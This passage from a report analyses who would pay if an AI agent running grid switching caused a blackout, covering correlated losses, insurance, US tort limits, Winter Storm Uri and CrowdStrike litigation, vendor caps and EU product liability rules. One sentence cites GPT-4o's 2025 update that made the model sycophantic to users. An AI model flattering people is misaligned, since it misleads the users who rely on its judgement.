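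No insurer or risk modeler seems to have published a comparable estimate for an AI failure. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, took a first step in September 2026 by sorting AI losses into six families (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). One is physical harm, including harm from AI that misdirects critical infrastructure, and another is the failure of a model or service that many firms depend on. CyberCube then drew a grid of these families against 11 types of insurance policy, but left every square blank because the entries would differ from insurer to insurer.

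In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They offer this as a worst case and do not model it in detail. They want risk modelers to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios and estimate the largest loss that insurers should plan for. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject getting attention.

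### When one defect strikes many operators

AI could make the worst losses larger if many operators depend on the same model, because one defect could make them all fail at once. Insurers call this correlated loss. Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1.2 billion blackout. The expected total loss is $120 million a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, two or more blackouts would happen in the same year about once in 230 years. An insurer that covered all ten operators with $2 billion in reserve would go bankrupt about that often, usually leaving $400 million of claims unpaid. But if all ten use one model, and a defect in it always causes all ten blackouts together, there is a 1% chance each year of losing $12 billion. The same insurer would then go bankrupt about once in 100 years and leave $10 billion unpaid.

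If the ten operators share a grid, the total might exceed $12 billion. A grid's usual safety margin covers the loss of only one piece of equipment, and operators rely on their neighbors for help after a failure. Simultaneous failures could exceed that margin and leave the neighbors unable to help.

Trout and colleagues report that three model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services behind AI agents. As an example of a change that reached many users at once, they cite OpenAI's 2025 update to make GPT-4o more agreeable, which it withdrew a week later because many people found the model sycophantic. They add that a single defect may not reach everyone, because each developer offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most firms that build applications keep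 a backup from another developer. A backup helps if the first model stops responding, but may not if that model keeps issuing wrong commands that look normal.

The 80% figure describes the general market for AI models, so it is weak evidence about the systems that operate switches and valves. The AI in industrial controllers and experimental switching agents is mostly specialized, so a defect in a popular chatbot model would not directly affect it.

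Differences in equipment also limit the damage. In the Lloyd's scenario, hackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective devices defeat the attack at 57% of them. Experts chose these figures to build a plausible scenario rather than measuring them, but the same reasoning applies to AI. One model could give ten operators the same bad advice and cause a blackout at only one, because the other nine had stricter limits on what the model could do.

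A shared defect usually causes simultaneous failures at many operators only if they also share a trigger. FirstEnergy's alarm software was a commercial product from GE, so other utilities with the same version presumably had the same bug, yet only FirstEnergy's alarms are known to have failed on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy had installed its last major update in 1998, whereas the developer of an AI model that runs in the cloud can change it for every customer on the same day. An attacker who finds an input that misleads one copy of the model can also try it on all the others.

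Correlated loss therefore seems to be a modest risk for industrial control today, but it would grow quickly if many operators adopted agents like the one in the running example. That growth would be hard to detect because, according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same developers, cloud companies or data sources. There seems to be no published figure for infrastructure.

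### Who would end up paying

The total loss is everything that victims lose, and a firm that causes a blackout may pay very little of it. Three narrower measures matter more for liability. The table applies them to the running example, assuming for simplicity that only the vendor is liable. Every figure except the total is invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Everything the victims lose | $1.2 billion |
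| Recoverable loss | What victims can win in court or by settlement | $200 million |
| Insured loss | What insurance policies cover, including the victims' own | $350 million |
| Collectable loss | What the liable firm and its insurers can actually pay | $70 million |

The recoverable loss here covers the patient's death, the factory's machines and similar harm to other people, but not lost sales. The vendor has $50 million of liability insurance and $20 million of its own, so victims collect $70 million, or about 6% of the total. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers now limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars, so the insurance figure is realistic.

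Insured loss can be larger than recoverable loss because it includes losses covered by policies that the victims bought for themselves. A shop insured against sales lost in a power cut might receive a payment even though it could never win a lawsuit. Its insurer usually can't recover that money from the vendor, since its claim is no stronger than the shop's. The payment therefore gives the vendor no reason to be careful.

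Lloyd's estimates show the same pattern on a larger scale. In the mildest version of its scenario, insurers pay $21.4 billion, about 9% of the lost output. Most of this goes to firms claiming for their own damage and lost income. Liability insurance of all kinds pays about $6.1 billion. That includes $2.3 billion, less than 1% of the lost output, for companies that supplied the generators, control systems and security software.

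Lloyd's reached that small figure even though it assumed that power companies would recover about 90% of what they sued suppliers for, and that courts would refuse to enforce the software firms' liability waivers. But in its scenario the power companies sue only for their own uninsured losses, not for their customers' much larger losses. Lloyd's also assumed that the power companies would pay their customers almost nothing, because regulated terms of service protect them from customers' lawsuits.

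If victims can't recover their losses, power companies have much less money at stake than the public does. In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, power companies lose $1.15 billion in electricity sales, less than 2% of the direct losses across the economy. At the same rate per MWh, those in the running example would lose about $19 million in sales while their customers lost $1.2 billion. Repairs, fines and angry regulators would add to the companies' costs, but most of the gap would probably remain.

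## How much would the operator have to pay?

If the blackout in the running example happened in New York, the operator would probably owe the victims nothing unless they proved gross negligence. If they did, it could plausibly owe about $180 million, or 15% of the $1.2 billion loss. In Texas, the organization that manages the grid would owe nothing even if the victims proved gross negligence. Courts have reached such results by restricting which losses count and who can sue, by requiring proof of more than ordinary carelessness, and by ruling that some public bodies can't be sued.

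### Lost sales

Of the limits on liability, the rule against recovering pure economic loss reduces the operator's payout the most. In October 2015 a gas storage field near Los Angeles began leaking, and it leaked for four months. About 15,000 people left the area, and local businesses lost customers. A martial arts school, a day care center and other businesses sued the gas company for negligence, without claiming any injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar 2019), a unanimous California Supreme Court held that they could not recover their lost income. Residents who alleged injury or damage to their homes were in a much stronger position, and the company later agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion to settle their claims.

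The court's main worry was where to limit liability. The businesses proposed covering everyone operating within five miles of the leak. The court saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, and not a supplier ten miles away that depended on both. New York's highest court had taken the same view in *532 Madison Avenue* (2001), after part of a tower collapsed and closed more than a dozen blocks of Manhattan for weeks. Shops that customers couldn't reach got nothing, because the court limited the owner's duty to people who had suffered injury or property damage.

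Cuéllar also argued that shops are better placed to insure against lost income. A shop knows roughly what a day's sales are worth, but a gas company can't predict how much income a whole suburb might lose, so insurers struggle to price that risk. This is a reasonable argument about the cheapest way to compensate shops, but it barely addresses prevention. The trial judge had raised that objection, warning that companies that escape the full cost of accidents "will underinvest in precautions". Cuéllar accepted that liability creates useful incentives but thought the difficulty of limiting it mattered more.

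It would be easier to limit who can claim after a blackout, because the operator's meters record who lost power and for how long. But the fear of an enormous bill is more justified, because millions of customers can lose money at once.

New Jersey is the one clear exception that Cuéllar found. A railroad fire there closed an airport terminal for 12 hours, and in *People Express* (1985) the state's supreme court let an airline sue for lost income because the railroad had reason to know that an identifiable group, including the airline, would suffer. Other courts have mostly declined to follow that decision. Cuéllar expressed no view on whether the same problems arise in cyberspace, which leaves some room to argue that software failures are different. That argument would probably not help much after a blackout, since shops lose sales in the same way whatever caused it.

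### People who are not customers

Courts also limit whom a utility owes a duty of care, which can defeat even a claim for physical injury. During the New York blackout of July 1977, which lasted about 25 hours, 77-year-old Julius Strauss had no running water because his building used an electric pump. He went to the basement for water and fell on the dark stairs. He had a contract with the utility, Con Edison, for his apartment, but the contract for the stairs was with his landlord. Kaye (1985), writing for the majority in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.*, held that Con Edison owed him no duty of care there, even though a jury in another case had already found the company grossly negligent.

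Kaye reasoned that if Strauss could sue, so could every visitor, delivery worker and shopper hurt in the dark, and Con Edison would face "crushing exposure to liability". Judge Meyer, one of two dissenters, objected that nobody had shown the claims would crush the company, and that it should have to prove they would. He said the majority's rule meant "the more persons injured through a tort-feasor's gross negligence, the less the responsibility". He seems right about the evidence, since the majority refused to order a hearing on how large the claims might be.

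A power cut can cause harm far away. After the 2003 blackout, sewage from New York treatment plants allegedly drifted into New Jersey bays, and officials closed the shellfish beds for more than two weeks. A group of clammers sued Con Edison, arguing that New Jersey law applied and imposed a duty on the company. Soto (2005), in *Armstrong v City of New York, Inc.*, applied New York law and dismissed the claim against Con Edison, partly because the clammers had no contract with it.

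Courts make some exceptions for people whom a contract was meant to benefit. A New York court let public housing tenants rely on their landlord's contract with Con Edison (decision reproduced by FindLaw). Commercial tenants in Manhattan's garment district had earlier failed with a similar argument.

### What customers agreed to

Customers have a contract, but its terms favor the utility. Con Edison's tariff, the set of terms and prices it files with its regulator, excludes liability for interruptions caused by the "ordinary negligence of employees, servants or agents". A customer therefore has to prove gross negligence, which New York courts define as a failure to exercise even slight care.

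Gross negligence is hard to prove. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Robert Balacki went without power for ten days and sued the Long Island Power Authority over spoiled food. Ciaffa (2013), in *Balacki v Long Is. Power Auth.*, agreed that the utility had been "inept and unprepared". Its outage management software, an old program that staff had patched for years, had contributed to the delays. Ciaffa thought fairness favored an award but dismissed the claim. The utility had done some planning, prioritized places such as hospitals, and brought in thousands of outside workers, which was enough to avoid a finding of gross negligence.

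A jury found Con Edison grossly negligent in the 1977 blackout and awarded a grocery chain $40,500 for spoiled food and lost business. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc.* (1981), two lightning strikes, 18 minutes apart, disconnected lines linking Con Edison to neighboring utilities. The chain blamed the company's conduct before and after the strikes. Among other things, Con Edison had sent home the technicians who ran its backup turbines.

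Jones (1984), in *Koch v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc.*, ruled that the small verdict prevented Con Edison from contesting gross negligence again when New York City sued. Claims from the blackout totaled more than $200 million. Con Edison had won several small-claims cases, but the court gave them no weight because small-claims procedures were informal. The first full trial after a blackout could therefore decide gross negligence for everybody, so the operator would have a strong reason to fight it hard or settle early.

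Even after gross negligence is established, victims cannot recover some losses. Jones let the city claim for injuries and damaged property, including damage by looters if Con Edison should have foreseen the looting. The city could not recover overtime pay for police and firefighters, or lost taxes and transit fares.

### Public operators

Governments can often block lawsuits altogether through sovereign immunity. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court extended this protection to ERCOT, the nonprofit corporation that manages most of the state's grid. Hecht treated ERCOT as part of a larger governmental system because a state commission controls its budget and operations and can remove it from its role (*CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas*). The court added in its summary of the ruling that immunity respects the separation of powers (Supreme Court of Texas, 2023). Four of the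 nine judges agreed that ERCOT was a governmental unit but would not have given it immunity.

The decision ended two disputes. CPS Energy, San Antonio's public utility, alleged that ERCOT had overcharged the market by $16 billion during Winter Storm Uri in 2021 by keeping emergency prices in force for 32 hours too long. Panda, a group of investors, sought more than $2 billion, alleging that misleading forecasts had persuaded it to build three power plants. The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023) reports that the ruling would probably also free ERCOT from thousands of claims for deaths, injuries and damage.

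If a bad recommendation from an AI tool in ERCOT's control room led to a blackout, people in Texas probably could not sue ERCOT.

Texas courts have been much more willing to enforce contracts from the same storm. In July 2026 a judge ordered CPS to pay two gas suppliers nearly $400 million for gas the utility had bought at storm prices, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge rules against CPS Energy in $400 million 2021 winter storm gas* (2026).

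### How the largest cases have ended

The lawsuits over Winter Storm Uri are the biggest test of these rules so far. Some homes had no heat for days, and several residents died. Thousands of people sued nearly every kind of company in the Texas electricity market. TCJL, a Texas group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, calls it a $10 billion case. The trial court dismissed the claims against ERCOT, the gas producers and the retailers. An appeals court ordered it to dismiss the claims against the power generators too, because they sell wholesale and had no duty to keep households supplied. In June 2025 the plaintiffs' challenge to that order was still pending.

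That left the companies that own the wires, including Oncor and CenterPoint. Curriden (2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at 20,000. In April 2024 another appeals court threw out their claims for ordinary negligence but, according to The Texas Lawbook, read the tariff as still allowing claims for gross negligence.

The Texas Supreme Court then rejected the gross negligence claims as written, but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them. Lehrmann, in *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC*, treated the first hours of the emergency differently from the rest because ERCOT had ordered immediate power cuts to save the grid and the companies had to obey. Poor decisions under that pressure could not amount to gross negligence.

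Poor planning beforehand, or inaction in the following days, still might. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had cut off gas facilities that supplied power plants, despite a warning about this risk nearly a decade earlier. They also alleged that one company's list of critical sites grew almost fivefold within days of the storm's arrival, which suggests the company could have made a better list earlier.

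To succeed, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies could have reduced the harm while still obeying ERCOT, and consciously chose not to. Curriden (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri Lawsuits Seeking Billions of Dollars Narrowed But Still Alive*, thought the court had given the plaintiffs a roadmap, while KERA News (2025) called it a "relatively narrow pathway".

Claimants lost again in the most recent ruling, in which a Houston appeals court dismissed a suit against numerous power providers by CirclesX, a firm set up to acquire and pursue claims from Winter Storm Uri (Davidson, 2026, *Court tosses investment firm’s Winter Storm Uri claims*). Almost six years after the storm, no wires company is known to have lost at trial.

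In May 2021, criminals locked some of Colonial Pipeline's business computers, and the company shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It stayed shut for about five days. Drivers sued over higher prices and gas station owners sued over lost sales, both alleging that Colonial had neglected its computer security. Neither group is known to have won damages. Their losses were purely economic, and most drivers had no contract with Colonial.

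It is too early to know who will have to pay for the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, or how much. The oil company Repsol estimated its loss at about €175 million. The Spanish government blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for having too few plants available to control voltage. It also blamed power companies whose plants had not controlled voltage as required. Red Eléctrica and the power companies blamed each other. No court is known to have awarded compensation for the blackout itself, and claimants may first have to show whose failure caused their loss.

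### Is it gross negligence to trust an untested AI agent?

No court seems to have answered this. In the closest precedent, *Food Pageant*, the grocery chain argued that Con Edison had put William Jurith in charge of the system that night although he lacked the necessary experience and knowledge. The jury didn't have to say which failing persuaded it, but Kaye later noted that the court that upheld the verdict had mentioned Con Edison's staffing decisions. A claimant could similarly argue that an operator who used an untested AI agent gave it a critical job without good evidence that it could do the job.

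The operator would cite *Balacki*, where bad software was not enough. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a hurricane had cut off Balacki's power and the software only slowed the repairs, whereas in the running example the agent causes the blackout.

In Texas, the claimant must show that the risk was extreme and that the defendant actually knew about it but went ahead anyway. New York's definition does not mention this. The Texas requirement could discourage testing, because an operator that never tested might truthfully say that it did not know of a dangerous fault, while one that found the fault and still used the agent would have a test report proving that it knew.

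Official warnings make it harder for operators to claim ignorance, and CISA has already advised them to keep a human in the loop when AI controls equipment. But guidance can also protect operators. According to Lehrmann, courts presume that a company was not consciously indifferent if guidelines plausibly required what it did. An operator could benefit from that presumption even if the guidelines turned out to be poor.

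Ordinary negligence is much easier to establish. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* explains that courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a firm is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In the first section's example, $2 million of testing prevented $5 million of expected loss each year, so an operator that skipped the testing would be negligent, but its customers would still get nothing under Con Edison's tariff.

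### Does a human supervisor protect the operator?

Many operators will have an employee approve the agent's commands. Htin argues that people in this position often can't supervise effectively. He cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot toward a blocked exit, although it had malfunctioned earlier and a clearly marked safe route was available. He also describes how an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the distracted safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in the driver's position a "liability sponge".

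Under one proposal, courts would treat a firm as negligent if it puts a human in the loop without designing the job around what people can actually do. Courts have not generally adopted this standard.

Blaming the supervisor doesn't usually help a company, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work. But it can help a utility whose tariff excludes liability for employees' ordinary negligence. If a control-room employee carelessly approves the agent's wrong command, the utility can argue that the exclusion applies. The supervisor's presence is also evidence of at least slight care. So a nominal supervisor might protect the operator quite well in New York, even if he had almost no chance of catching the mistake.

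Claimants would do better to challenge how the operator designed the supervisor's job. If the supervisor had five seconds to approve each command, and the operator's records showed that he had approved all 10,000 so far, a jury might well decide that the operator knew nobody was really checking.

### The three claims in the running example

Suppose the operator is a private New York utility that supplies the hospital, the factory and the shops directly.

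The patient's family suffered the worst loss but may have the weakest claim. The hospital is the customer, so under *Strauss* the utility probably owed the patient no duty, even if the utility was grossly negligent. The family could argue that a hospital buys power for its patients' benefit, much as a public landlord buys it for its tenants. They might have a better chance of winning against the hospital, for instance if its backup generator failed.

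The factory is a customer with damaged machines. If it proves gross negligence, it can recover for the machines and probably for production lost because they were broken. It would struggle to recover for production lost only because the power was off. An English court made this distinction in *Spartan Steel* (1973), after a contractor cut a cable supplying a steelworks. The steelworks recovered for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit on further batches it could not melt without power.

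The shops are customers too, but nothing they own was damaged. A recent appeals ruling, summarized in the New York Appellate Digest, held that gross negligence claims, like ordinary negligence claims, require physical injury or property damage. A grocer whose food spoiled might also recover lost business, as Food Pageant did, but a bookshop with no damage would recover nothing for negligence. The shops' best chance is to sue for breach of contract, because the rule against pure economic loss mainly limits negligence claims.

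The table estimates what the operator would have to pay. As before, it assumes that $200 million of the $1.2 billion loss is injury and property damage, and the other $1 billion is lost income. It also assumes that 90% of the injury and property damage falls on direct customers, and that they could prove half of the lost income. The $200 million is a rough guess, but in one estimate for the 2003 blackout, spoiled or lost goods were less than a sixth of the total.

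| What the court finds | Operator pays | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has immunity | $0 | 0% |
| Ordinary negligence | $0 | 0% |
| Gross negligence, physical harm only | $180 million | 15% |
| Gross negligence, customers' lost income included | $680 million | 57% |

The operator might recover part of any payment from the vendor. The amount also depends on the type of accident. If the wrong command had started a wildfire in California, the operator could owe for burned property even if it was not at fault.

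Gross negligence is hard to prove, so the operator's expected payment is much smaller than the figures in the last two rows. If it had a 10% chance of paying $180 million after a blackout, its expected payment would be $18 million, or 1.5% of the loss.

The standard may also encourage the wrong kind of testing. Suppose an untested agent has a 1% chance each year of causing the blackout, and a jury would then have a 50% chance of finding gross negligence. The operator's expected bill is $900,000 a year. Thorough testing for $2 million a year halves the chance of a blackout and cuts the chance of that finding to 10%. The expected bill falls to $90,000, but the testing costs more than it saves the operator. Now suppose the operator instead spends $100,000 a year on a token test that finds no faults but looks like care to a jury, and so also cuts the chance of the finding to 10%. The expected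 bill falls to $180,000, and the operator saves $620,000 a year after paying for the test. These probabilities are invented, and a jury might see through a token test. Still, an operator that has done enough to show slight care has little more to gain in court from testing thoroughly.

### How Germany would treat the same blackout

Germany makes operators pay in more cases but limits the amount. Section 18 of its low-voltage connection ordinance covers most homes and shops. If a customer's property is damaged, the law presumes that the operator was negligent unless the operator proves otherwise. For property damage caused by ordinary negligence, the operator owes each customer up to €5,000. For pure economic loss, it owes money only if it was grossly negligent, but the law presumes this too unless the operator proves otherwise. The limit is again €5,000 per customer.

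Liability for the whole event is also capped. An operator with more than a million such customers pays at most €40 million for property damage and €8 million for economic loss, unless it caused the harm intentionally. These customers could therefore recover no more than €48 million in total, or roughly 4% to 5% of the $1.2 billion loss. If all the claims came from such customers, a careless operator would pay up to €40 million in Germany and nothing in New York. A grossly negligent operator would probably pay much more in New York than in Germany.

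The patient's family would be better off in Germany. The limits don't apply to death or injury, and German negligence law protects people's lives whether or not they have a contract with the firm that harmed them. The family would still have to show that the operator's carelessness caused the death.

A shop in Germany would also have less to prove, because the operator, which has the agent's logs and test records, would have to show that it was not grossly negligent. That would be difficult if it could not reconstruct what its agent had done, so it has a reason to keep good records. The low liability limits, however, give it less reason to spend much on testing.

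### Fines and costs that customers don't cover

To penalize an operator, a regulator doesn't need to show that it was a customer or that its property was damaged. After the September 2011 blackout in Arizona and California, the US energy regulator reached settlements totaling about $38 million with five organizations, and let them spend much of the money on improving reliability. One of the five, a public body called the Imperial Irrigation District, settled for $12 million.

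At $10,000 per MWh, that blackout would have cost customers at most about $940 million, so the penalties came to at least 4% of the loss. At the same rate, the operator in the running example would pay about $48 million, which is more than the $18 million it could expect to lose in New York's courts. The regulator would not have to prove gross negligence, only that the operator broke a rule, and that may not be difficult. For example, it could penalize the operator for running the grid without the required safety margin, whether or not any rule mentioned AI.

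A fine can be tiny compared with the disruption a failure causes. After Colonial's pipeline was shut down for several days, the US pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of just under $1 million, partly because the company had not prepared properly for a manual restart.

A regulator that sets a utility's prices can also punish it by disallowing costs it should have avoided, which means refusing to let it recover them from customers. Such a utility normally recovers its reasonable costs from customers, and Meyer pointed out in *Strauss* that Con Edison could ask to raise its rates to pay court judgments. If the regulator allowed that, customers would be paying for their own compensation, and shareholders would have little reason to demand more care.

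A regulator can make an operator pay far more than an ordinary fine. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, the state regulator imposed penalties of $1.6 billion on the utility PG&E, including about $850 million for safety work that shareholders had to fund. In the running example, a regulator could bar the operator from charging customers for the AI agent, the repairs and any damages, even if most of the victims had lost in court.

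## When would the AI vendor have to pay?

In the running example, the vendor would probably owe the operator about one year's fees, because software contracts usually cap what the vendor must pay. The cap doesn't bind the patient's family or the factory, who never agreed to it, so the vendor may face greater liability to them than to the operator. But outside the European Union (EU), they would probably have to prove the vendor was careless, and even the EU's new rules don't help businesses such as the factory.

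### What the contract usually says

According to the law firm Ashurst, firms in an AI supply chain can divide risk through the usual warranties, indemnities and liability caps. A common cap is the fees paid over the previous twelve months, so if the operator pays the vendor $3 million a year, the cap would be $3 million. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, so the vendor may owe nothing for some of the operator's losses.

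A warranty is a promise about what the product will do. Vendors often promise only that their software will work roughly as the manual describes, and offer a repair or a refund if it doesn't. An operator would want a much more specific promise, such as that the agent will never disconnect two lines at once without approval. Vendors have reason to refuse, because it is hard to predict everything a system built on a large model will do. But without such a promise, the operator may struggle to show that a wrong command broke the contract.

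The vendor's contract with the model developer probably protects the vendor even less. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 also capped liability at twelve months' fees and supplied the models "as is". Their indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's costs if someone else sues, mainly covered claims about copyright and other intellectual property, so it would not help a vendor facing a claim over a patient's death. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned customers from automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. A vendor whose agent switched lines unsupervised would have broken that rule, giving the developer another defense.

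If the vendor pays the developer $200,000 a year, it can pass at most that amount of liability on to the developer. The contracts would then leave the vendor with up to $3 million of a $1.2 billion loss and the developer with almost nothing. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organizations that use their systems, even though those organizations are often weaker and less able to spot the risks. The committee was discussing discrimination and privacy, but its description fits a small utility well.

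A cap this low also removes most of the reason to test. The $2 million test in the first section would halve a 1% annual chance of a blackout. For a vendor that can lose at most $3 million, that would save only $15,000 a year in expected payments. The vendor might still run the test to win customers.

### When gross negligence removes the cap

New York courts won't enforce a clause that limits a grossly negligent firm's liability to a nominal payment. For contracts between businesses, though, they define gross negligence more strictly than in the Con Edison cases. The conduct must show reckless indifference to other people's rights and come close to deliberate wrongdoing. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), the state's highest court let a jury decide whether a fire-alarm company had met that standard after its dispatcher disregarded signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper.

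English law has no such general rule. Firms can mostly set their own limits on liability, as Whittaker notes, and a cap can cover gross negligence too unless the contract says otherwise. But a statute bars firms from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and some standard terms must be reasonable.

Where gross negligence does remove the cap, the vendor would owe much more. If the operator had to pay victims $180 million, as in one outcome in the previous section, and tried to recover it from the vendor, the vendor would owe $3 million for ordinary carelessness and possibly most of the $180 million for gross negligence. It probably wouldn't owe all of it, because the operator was also grossly negligent in that outcome.

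### Delta and CrowdStrike

The most important lawsuit over such a cap is about a faulty security update, not AI. On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's analysis later found that the update called for 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing input, it read memory it was not supposed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

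CrowdStrike checked the update, but a bug in the validation check let it pass "despite containing problematic content data", as the company put it (quoted in Gizmodo).

The outage cost US Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, not counting smaller firms and most of the rest of the world. Delta, the hardest-hit US airline, canceled about 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyers said in August 2024 that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. If they are right, Delta could recover less than 2% of its loss unless it gets around the cap.

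Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October, alleging gross negligence, among other things. It complained that CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once instead of in stages (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike countersued and asked the court to dismiss Delta's case (ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*). It argued that Delta's claims outside the contract were improper under Georgia law, and that the contract allowed it to update Delta's systems, ch-aviation reported.

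On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike go ahead. Delta had alleged that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, and CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her as calling the standard at this stage "indulgent". The court has to assume that Delta's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

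Ellerbe also allowed a computer trespass claim, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorized backdoor. Reports disagree about the other claims. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says she dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and suggests that the contract will limit any damages. ch-aviation says the suit could proceed except for two withdrawn claims, and that the fraud allegations deserved further review.

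No later ruling in the case seems to be public, and no trial or settlement is known as of early December 2026, more than two years after the outage.

If the case reaches trial, CrowdStrike will argue that Delta caused much of its own loss. Other airlines recovered faster, and both CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated computer systems and said the airline had turned down help. Delta's chief executive said CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free advice, while CrowdStrike said its own chief executive had contacted him personally and got no answer (Fortune, 2024). The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta's slow recovery and closed the inquiry in 2026 (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

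People without a contract have done worse against CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The court held that a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services. That reasoning applies only to airlines, so it wouldn't protect a vendor after a blackout. The passengers have done slightly better against Delta. In January 2026 a judge let them pursue some previously dismissed claims, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

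CrowdStrike's investors also lost their suit, which accused the company of misleading them before the outage. The judge found too little to suggest that executives had a motive to mislead or had been severely reckless about the truth of their statements (Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026)).

One hint of a private payment comes from United Airlines' cyber insurer. The insurer has told a court that it owes United nothing because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. CrowdStrike could be one of those third parties, but so could another insurer.

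Delta's best argument is that CrowdStrike skipped an easy test that would have caught the fault. An operator suing an AI vendor would look for a similar test. If the agent gave the wrong command in any simulation of an ordinary summer afternoon, a vendor that had never run one would be in much the same position as CrowdStrike. A claim of gross negligence would be much weaker if the agent went wrong only during a rare combination of weather, maintenance and sensor errors. The threat of losing the cap therefore gives vendors a good reason to run the obvious tests, but much less reason to look for rare faults.

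### The EU's new product liability rules

Third parties will soon have a better claim in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. As in product liability generally, an injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

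A vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes injured people under the new rules. If a defect in the underlying model made the agent defective, the model developer may also be liable as the maker of a component, and the victim can then claim the full amount from either firm. An agent sold before the deadline could still come under the new rules if an update later changes it substantially.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant shows enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

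If the product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, for example because the technology is complicated, needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In most EU countries, a vendor can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defense depends on what was knowable anywhere, so a vendor can't use it just because it chose not to look for the defect.

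These are strong rights, but few of the victims in the running example have them. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss or damage to property used exclusively for business, so under it the factory gets nothing for its broken machines and the shops get nothing for their lost sales. National negligence law may still help the factory.

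The patient's family is in a much better position than in New York. They don't need a contract with anyone to claim compensation. If the hospital's backup generator also failed, the vendor's liability would stay the same, because the directive doesn't reduce compensation when another party contributed to the harm. The vendor would have to pay the family and then try to recover a share from the hospital.

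Households could claim for spoiled food. The old rules generally excluded property damage below €500, but the new directive has no minimum, and a consumer group could combine many small claims. The total would still be modest. Households bore 2% to 4% of outage losses in the Texas survey, which would be $24 million to $48 million of the $1.2 billion, and much of that is inconvenience rather than damage.

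Businesses might have gained more from a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, explained that the directive covered fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Claimants, including companies, would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and in some cases presumed that the fault led to the system's output. That might have helped the factory, but national law would still have determined whether shops could recover lost sales.

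### Is software a product in the United States?

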